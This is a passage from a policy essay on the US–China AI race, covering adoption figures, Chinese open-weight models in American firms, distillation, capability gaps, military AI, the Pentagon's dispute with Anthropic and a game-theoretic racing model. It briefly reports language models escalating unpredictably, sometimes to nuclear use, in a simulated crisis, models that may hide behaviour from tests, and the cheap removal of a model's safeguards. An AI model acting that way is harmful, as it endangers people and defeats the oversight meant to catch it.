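| McKinsey, March 2025 | An organisation uses AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | CSIS |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | A person of working age uses AI | 26.3% | 15.4% | CSIS |

China is ahead of the United States, level with it or behind it, depending on the row of the table. Microsoft's percentages put China behind, but they would still mean about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, because China has so many more people.

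China's clearest lead is in factories. It had 2,027,200 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. But many factory robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) counts about 105 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States. By those figures, the United States has more robots per thousand workers, about 30 compared with China's 19.

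American and Chinese AI companies also specialise in different fields. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a study of 1,181 AI developers by the research organisation RAND. The study found American companies concentrated in software, health care, science and cybersecurity, while Chinese companies were more often in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. RAND counted companies that make AI, so its results reflect what is on offer more than what customers use.

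None of these figures covers government separately, and the evidence on government use consists of examples. Klaassen and McDonald report that 260 Chinese hospitals use models from the company DeepSeek, and they think China may be years ahead in deployment generally. The surveys don't support a claim that broad. CSIS considers it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion, partly because Chinese companies have been slow to move to cloud computing, which makes new software easier to install. Ding himself told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

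Use is also a poor measure of benefit. Tabarrok cites a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Some may have used AI to do more with the same staff, but others had probably just started using it to write emails.

### Chinese models in American companies

After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported on 20 November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The chairmen attribute much of China's progress to capabilities extracted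 from American models. They also see a deliberate, state-supported strategy to make other countries dependent, and warn that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

The companies' own accounts are less alarming. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It runs them on servers in the United States, so little user data is likely to reach China. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures like Ramp's can miss this kind of use. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised the original.

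The chairmen compare this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison fits the difficulty of tracing the models better than the difficulty of removing them. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Moonshot and Alibaba can't switch off a downloaded model, though they can charge for the next version or withhold it.

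By Ding's theory, American companies that use cheap Chinese models help the United States, because the productivity gains are American. Edelman says companies have told him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made the same point, which serves its own interests, quoting experts who said that curbs would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). By Sacks's test, however, American companies' use of Chinese models counts against the United States, because it is losing customers at home.

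Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, make sellers list the models inside their products, and build up American open-weight models. A bill already before Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Developing cheap American models seems the most promising of these ideas, and would address the points both Ding and Sacks raise.

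None of this would address the worst danger in the report. The chairmen say that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its maker had considered too dangerous to release. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Criminals will download it whatever American companies do, and an equally capable American open-weight model would pose the same problem.

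### Does trust slow adoption or make it possible?

Accelerationists say safety rules slow adoption, but Klaassen and McDonald argue that AI can't spread widely in a democracy without outside testing, openness and protection for workers. They say workers and customers will resist systems they doubt. In the 2025 survey they cite, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

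People can use AI without trusting it. In Microsoft's figures, a larger share of Americans than of Chinese people used AI in 2025, although far fewer Americans trusted it, and American businesses have kept adopting it since. People often use things they don't trust if those things are useful and the stakes are low. Klaassen and McDonald think Chinese trust comes mainly from decades in which new technology visibly improved people's lives, rather than from safety rules, and under a government that protects privacy and civil liberties far less than the US government does. That suggests trust depends on benefits at least as much as on rules.

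Their argument is stronger where a mistake could kill someone or where other people can refuse the technology. A patient can refuse an AI diagnosis, a union can strike over new software, and a town can reject a data centre. Edelman says local opposition to data centres has grown quickly as AI has become unpopular. A serious accident could slow adoption more than years of testing would, though nobody has measured either effect.

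Heavy regulation hasn't kept AI out of health care. In the Census survey, 27.6 percent of American businesses in health care and social assistance used AI in early autumn 2026, slightly more than businesses in general. But a clinic that uses AI to write up notes or book appointments counts the same as one that uses it to read scans, and medical safety rules hardly apply to notes and bookings.

The economic harm from caution therefore depends on what a rule slows down. A rule that made every business test every chatbot would delay the spread that Ding thinks makes countries rich. Training frontier models more slowly would leave Airbnb's assistant running as before, and companies have years of work to do in putting existing models to use. If Ding is right about AI, slowing frontier training would do fairly little economic harm for now. It would do more if the next models were so much better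 that they spread without that work.

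## Is China running the same race?

The strategic case for speed assumes that China has the same goal as the leading American labs. Chinese companies do compete with American ones to build capable models, and the Chinese government wants AI to make the country richer and stronger. But there is much less evidence that the government is racing to build superintelligence.

### What China's plans say

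China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set out its "AI+" initiative in an order to every province and ministry. The initiative is meant to put AI to work in six fields, including industry, science and government, and the order goes into detail about crop breeding, elder care and public tenders. The target is for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include AI-powered phones and internet-connected cars, so the rate will rise partly because people replace old phones.

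The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It does call for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, which China would also need if it wanted to build AGI.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments. It devotes less than half a sentence to AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before.

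The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina collection that the Chinese government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that officials think it is worth exploring but not urgent. She also points out that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a wide range of uses more than a humanlike mind. But that term is also the usual Chinese one for AGI, so the wording doesn't show which meaning the planners intended.

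### Money and chips

A government would probably leave a secret project out of its published plans, but it would struggle to hide the money and chips. Kyle Chan told the Brookings podcast that American spending on data centres and computing is estimated to reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027, driven by the pursuit of AGI. Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, has raised a total of about $2 billion, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the gap because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba, which has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design, would be a fairer match for Microsoft. Still, Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

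China's chips are also scattered. Many state companies and agencies run their own small data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium writes in the DigiChina collection that only about 28 percent of Chinese organisations use cloud computing, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. The Five-Year Plan would connect data centres in a national network that sends work to idle machines. This would make better use of China's existing chips, but it would not produce the huge, tightly connected clusters that companies use to train frontier models. The plan also mentions exploring such clusters, but the government has so far made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state-led AGI project would need to do, according to Transformer.

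### Is the race an American story?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race for decisive strategic advantage is a fiction, and a dangerous one because believing in it could start a real race. If Americans rush because they believe China is rushing, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to rush too. An article in Transformer makes much the same case, but it draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it isn't independent support.

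Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want it in every factory, school and hospital, but AGI isn't their overriding goal. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so the comparison with electricity may understate its ambitions.

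American labs mostly expect to reach AGI by giving language models more and more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. This is a disagreement about how to build AGI. Zhu runs an institute for general AI, so he presumably wants to build it, and a robotics programme could be his way of trying.

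Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the race is only American. A lab that stays out for lack of chips and money might join if it got more chips, and from outside it would look just like a lab with no interest in racing.

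The American government isn't fully committed to an AGI race either, since some of Trump's advisers have dismissed the idea that AGI is near. Chan describes a race among American labs to build AGI first. On present evidence, the contest is mainly between companies, most of them American.

### The evidence for a race on both sides

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, as have the heads of two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Alibaba.

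The Chinese state helps AI companies mostly by making Chinese technology cheaper. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina collection that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when government bodies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips because it would otherwise have trouble winning large public contracts. Sun stresses that the state does not tell companies which models to build. Its support makes AI projects cheaper whether they aim at AGI or at a customer-service chatbot.

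The Five-Year Plan also gives priority to what the People's Liberation Army calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and information networks, according to the defence publisher Janes. This is good evidence that China wants a better-equipped army than America's, but weak evidence that it wants a decisive strategic advantage through AGI, because none of it requires superintelligence.

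Chinese officials also use the language of a race. Chorzempa finds China's Five-Year Plan strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan urges the country to "storm heavily fortified positions" and to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". On the Brookings podcast, David Edelman agreed with Chan that "race" is too simple a word, but he thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China". He said that in the United States it serves more to justify policies after the fact. This is almost the reverse of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, though Edelman was speaking of technological competition in general and Ó hÉigeartaigh of a race for dominance.

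Supporters of speed can also reply that Beijing's present aims matter less than its companies' abilities. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI at some point. If Chinese labs are only months behind when that happens, the government could join the race late at little disadvantage.

### Distillation

One way to stay close to the leader is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, such as programming problems, and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model acquires much of the stronger model's skill, and its developer avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce it. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

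On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice.

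People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). *GLM-5.3*, Interconnects' analysis of the model that Zhipu announced in August, concludes that the model's success is "really not a distillation story".

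Distillation shows that Chinese companies want to match American models, but not that they could overtake them. A company that relied heavily on distillation would have less to learn from if the American labs slowed down.

### How far behind is China?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a rough measure of China's lag behind the US. Estimates range from about two to seven months.

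| Estimate | What the tests cover | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 when the weights came out) |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |

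*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model on public sale to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached that level 93 days before 3 December. The leading model by 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

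Even 64 days overstates China's delay in one respect. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the gap was 52 days. But Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the real gap is wider.

The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. On its index, which combines several tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, therefore place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

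Epoch's estimate differs from Raschka's figure partly because they count to different dates. Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. GLM-5.3's weights had been due at the end of August, because Zhipu held them back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Epoch had counted only to the end of August, as Raschka does for his 64 days, the gap would have been about five months.

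That still leaves a difference of nearly three months, though an American government test found a Chinese model stronger at hacking than at other work. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable overall as a model from December 2025 and matched one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. Britain's AI Security Institute gave GLM-5.2 short hacking tasks and found it level with models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Developers can also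 prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of results on 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

A gap of about three to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for publicly released models. That is short enough that the Chinese government could change its mind without starting from nothing. But these estimates compare the quality of models. A country that wanted AI to do most of its research would also need enough chips to run enormous numbers of copies, and China is much further behind in chips.

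### How China sees the American debate

Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September 2026, which put them at odds with Washington. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that several Chinese experts interviewed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw little real conflict in the dispute. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that officials want to preserve American technological dominance and that companies want to stop their competitors from catching up. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

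The experts are partly right about Amodei. He asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay where he asked companies to slow down. But someone can want to stay ahead of China while sincerely fearing the loss of control of AI. The experts' account also leaves out the Americans who want to ban superintelligence, even though a ban would stop American companies first.

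American talk of a race seems to make it harder for people in China to argue for stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China, Transformer reports. This is only one remark, but it describes the kind of effect Ó hÉigeartaigh warns about.

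China has also begun to protect its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app. It exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

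The Chinese government seems to regard AI as more than just another useful technology, since it would otherwise have less reason to write such rules. But it also makes it easy for Chinese companies to give their best models away, which it would hardly do if it believed it was in a race for permanent dominance.

### What would show a two-sided race?

The clearest sign of a change in China's aim would be a decision to pool several companies' chips in one project to train a far larger model. Another would be an order to stop publishing the weights of the best models, especially if officials also restricted what researchers could publish. Replacing the AI+ targets for the use of models with a national target for their abilities would also suggest a change. More military drones or more AI in factories would not, because China wants those anyway.

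If Beijing took these steps soon after the United States launched its own crash programme, they would be evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning as much as for Aschenbrenner's.

Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China could help show whether Chinese labs lack the desire to race or only the computing power. If Chinese buyers use most of these chips to train much larger models, a shortage of computing power was probably holding the labs back. If they mainly use them to run existing models for factories, hospitals and phone apps, Chan's description of China will look right.

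## Does the case for speed hold for the military?

The military case for speed doesn't depend on superintelligence. China and the Pentagon both want AI throughout their forces, whatever they think about AGI. Supporters of speed argue that the side that fits AI into its forces fastest will win, even if the AI is fairly ordinary. Recent wars support this argument for some jobs, such as steering a drone over the last stretch to its target. The argument is much weaker for decisions that could start or widen a war.

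Some of the most vocal supporters of fast military adoption sell the technology. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, argued in a 2023 New York Times essay that America's adversaries would not pause to debate whether to build AI weapons. Palantir sells the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets. In August 2025 the US Army agreed to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". Scale sells training data and testing, and two months later it won a Pentagon contract for AI agents that help plan military operations.

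Pentagon officials also argue for adopting AI quickly. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks the Pentagon has used too little AI in the past. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates."

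### The Pentagon's strategy

Hegseth made this official policy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He offers no evidence for this comparison and doesn't define alignment. An AI researcher would think he was accepting models that don't reliably do what their users intend, though he may have meant imperfect agreement among the Pentagon's own offices.

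The memorandum starts seven projects and sets deadlines. One project is on drone swarms, and another is on AI agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

| What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Officials justify any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office | 7 days |
| Each service, command and agency picks at least three more projects to speed up | 30 days |
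| The forces receive the newest commercial models | 30 days after public release |
| The AI office sets tests of whether models are "objective" | 90 days |
| The seven projects give their first demonstrations | 6 months |
| AI contracts allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |

Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and a new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Thirty days may be plenty of time to test a chatbot that drafts memos, but testers would have the same month to find out how a new model fails in software that helps choose targets, and would have to start again when the next model came out.

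### What armies gain

AI can shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes exercises in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the targeting work of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In an exercise, however, no real enemy is trying to jam the network or feed it false data.

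AI also makes cheap weapons more useful. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, but jamming often cuts its link to the pilot just before impact. Software that recognises the target can steer the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At those rates an army needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The software can be far simpler than a frontier model, and a person has usually chosen the target before it takes over.

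Armies that adopt AI early also learn from using it. Ukrainian units report faults to manufacturers and get improved drones within weeks, a pace no peacetime laboratory could match. But Russia learns too, and has fielded its own AI-guided drones. Years of rapid adaptation brought neither side a quick victory. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that an army without such weapons would be at a serious disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a short lead in adopting them wins wars.

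### What can go wrong

Automated weapons have killed people on their own side. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. In both cases, the operators had seconds to overrule a system that was usually right.

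A similar problem may have arisen in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a check had found about 10 percent of its identifications wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently. If the officers were right, the system could have wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people.

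Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, worries about a "flash war", in which two armies' systems could react to each other faster than any officer could follow. He compares it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points before it recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. No outsider can halt a war the way an exchange can halt trading. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five sometimes escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now badly out of date, so the result is a reason to test current models but doesn't predict what they would do.

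Unmanned weapons can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling off the strike would have been harder if a pilot had died.

Speed also worsens the security dilemma, in which each side's defence looks like a threat to the other. Suppose the United States builds AI that finds missile launchers quickly, to protect Taiwan. Chinese commanders can't tell whether it is also meant for a first strike, so they put their missiles on higher alert, and American officers take that as preparation for an attack. Neither side can assess the other's AI by counting it, as it could with missiles. Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race", and China's Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, so each government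 can cite the other's documents as a reason to hurry.

If one side slowed down alone, that wouldn't solve this, because the other might carry on. But the result of Hegseth's comparison depends on what the AI is used for. If the army fields a drone too early and it misses, that wastes a few hundred dollars, and the next version will be better. An early-warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack could set off a war that leaves no chance to fix the system.

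### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials told the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, and it already permitted offensive cyber operations. But it would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

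Amodei objected to autonomous warfare on practical grounds, saying that Claude couldn't yet do it reliably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and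 the second that the government could not do without it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

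Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

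On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority applied a 2018 law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that the majority accepted the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't help its case either, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train those too.

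The judges also disagreed about an episode in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the case file, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The California court noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

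The two rulings don't conflict on the definition of a supply-chain risk, because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court on that point. They do conflict on why the Pentagon acted. The California court found that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

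On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

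The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how to fight, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology is a risk even if it means well. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this case. The argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker one for forbidding every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. The California court said the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

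The dispute also fits badly with Hegseth's strategy. In January he told the forces to use the newest models and accept imperfect alignment. In March Michael justified removing one of the best models partly by warning that AI can "drift" and hide biases. Those are reasonable worries about any supplier's AI, and thorough testing is the obvious way to investigate them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

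Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China gave a vaguer account, in which the two countries would keep AI "always under human control".

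The agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its written summary of the meeting.

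The wording matters because Bessent described the agreement in several ways. One version, human involvement in "any" military decision, would cover each strike. But he also said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved", and a general could satisfy that by approving an attack and letting a swarm of drones pick its own targets. Nobody has defined "major" or said whether a person with 20 seconds to approve a name counts as involved. There is also no way to check compliance, because an inspector who examined a drone might not be able to tell whether it waits for permission, and a software update could change whether it does.

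Washington had punished Anthropic for refusing to support autonomous killing, and nine months later it endorsed a limit on autonomous warfare. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because a government can accept a limit from a treaty partner that it won't accept from a supplier. But the endorsement means the administration sees some military uses of AI as too dangerous to leave to machines, even in a race. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the US and China agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they had already agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Either the plan or the work on crisis communications would be a natural place to write down the limit, starting with nuclear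 forces and early warning, where a few minutes' delay could prevent a war.

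## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

An agreement like the one between Trump and Xi will last only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists study such incentives by writing down what each player can do and how much it values each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Advocates of caution say that racing makes everyone neglect safety, while advocates of speed say that whoever slows down alone will lose. Each claim holds in some models and fails in others, depending on a few assumptions.

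### The lead divided by enmity

Much of the later work builds on a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

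A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. So it stays behind as long as

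s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because its payoff from letting the leader win is also (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the same lead gives a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

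This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but the runner-up's enmity matters as much as the lead. If American chip controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised China's enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would still be 0.5.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can also increase the danger. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

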